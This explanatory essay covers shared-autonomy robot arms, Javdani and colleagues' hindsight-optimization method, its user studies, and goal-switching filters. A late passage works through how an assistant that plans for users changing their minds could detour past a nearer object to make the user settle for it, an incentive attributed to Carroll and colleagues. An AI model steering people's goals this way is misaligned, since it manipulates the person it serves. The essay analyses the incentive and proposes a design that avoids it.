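In shared autonomy, the user and the robot control the same arm. Many earlier systems predict one goal and help with it once they are confident enough. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, help with all the possible goals at once. Their robot looks for the action a that minimises

Σ b(m) C(s, u, a, m)

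where b(m) is the probability of goal m, u is the user's latest joystick input, and C is the total cost still to come if m is the goal and the robot acts optimally for it after a. If the cup and the bowl both lie ahead, the robot moves forward straight away, without knowing which one the user wants.

This calculation assumes that the robot will learn the true goal at the next step, an approximation called hindsight optimization. The robot therefore never acts just to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because the user keeps providing input anyway and people are likely to find repeated questions frustrating.

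Weighting also reduces the effect of false alarms. When the arm is midway between two objects in opposite directions, the strength of the help is proportional to the difference between their probabilities. With a switching probability of 0.05, the robot in the earlier example pushes towards the cup at 99 percent of full strength after ten moves. One contrary move weakens the push to about 30 percent without reversing it, and a second makes the robot push towards the bowl at 67 percent.

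Javdani and colleagues' own filter has no switching term, because they assume the goal never changes. In the same example, their robot would still push towards the cup at 80 percent of full strength after nine moves towards the bowl. The user could still reach the bowl, but she would have to work against the robot's assistance most of the way.

They tested the method with ten people who had experience in robotics. Each used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with the new method and once with a method that predicts a goal and then blends in help. The new method was faster (p = 0.006) and needed less joystick movement (p = 0.021). But participants' average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the new method), though this preference for blending wasn't statistically significant in so small a group. They felt significantly more in control with blending,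 and one complained that the new method seemed to have "a mind of its own".

An extended version of the work, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), adds a study in which people used a robot arm to spear one of three pieces of food. The study recruited 23 people and excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. Participants got the piece they wanted significantly more often with the new method than with blending (p = 0.0498, just under the usual threshold of 0.05) or without help (p = 0.021).

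In the food study, participants named their piece before they started to steer, and in the grasping study they picked up the objects in a random order, so neither study tests a change of mind. An experimenter could test this by signalling participants halfway through some trials to go for a different object. The delay would be the time from the signal until the robot's help favours the new object. The trials without a signal would show how often the robot switches to helping with a different object without cause.

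The switching probability would also need to be adjusted to the system's rate of 50 updates a second. If users keep a goal for ten seconds on average, the probability of a change between updates is only 0.002. At this rate, a slip such as a half-second twitch produces 25 contrary readings, and a filter that treats each one as separate evidence may well infer a new goal.

### When the help changes the evidence

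Once the robot moves the arm, the arm's path no longer shows only what the user wants. Suppose the filter gives the cup a probability of 0.6, the user takes her hand off the joystick, and the robot moves the arm towards the cup. If the filter counted this as the user's own move, the probability would rise to 0.93, and after a second move to 0.99, although she had done nothing. Javdani and colleagues call this positive feedback and avoid it by inferring the goal only from the joystick inputs.

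A user's inputs can still depend on the help. Javdani and colleagues assume that users steer as if the robot weren't helping, but their recordings show otherwise. Some participants who liked the new method let the robot do most of the task and used the joystick only to correct it. One of them never pushed in a direction in which the robot was already moving towards all the objects. Participants who preferred blending often steered against the robot.

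The filter can mistake a correction of the robot's motion for a change of goal. If the robot approaches the cup too fast, the user may pull back to slow it down, and a filter that doesn't account for the robot's help will count this as a move towards the bowl. With a switching probability of 0.05, two such corrections make the bowl the most probable goal. The robot then pulls towards the bowl, and the user has to correct it again. A fixed-goal filter would be less likely to make this error after a long approach, so adding a switching term makes it more important to model how users respond to help. One way is to use recordings made with the help switched on to estimate the probability of each input given both the goal and the robot's last action. Javdani and colleagues go further and suggest treating the interaction as a game, in which each side responds to the other.

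The help may also change the user's goal. A user whose arm ends up beside the bowl may settle for the bowl. Suppose the cup is 20 moves away and the bowl is 5. Passing the bowl on the way to the cup adds 2 moves, but gives the user a 30 percent chance of settling for the bowl. The expected number of moves is then 0.7 × 22 + 0.3 × 5 = 16.9, which is less than 20, so a robot that planned for this change of goal and minimised the number of moves would take the detour. Carroll and colleagues found this incentive in assistants that serve whatever the person wants at the time.

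Javdani and colleagues' robot has no such incentive, because it evaluates its actions for each goal as if that goal were permanent. To keep this protection while letting the robot follow a person's change of mind, a designer can use the switching term to update the goal probabilities but leave it out of the robot's planning.
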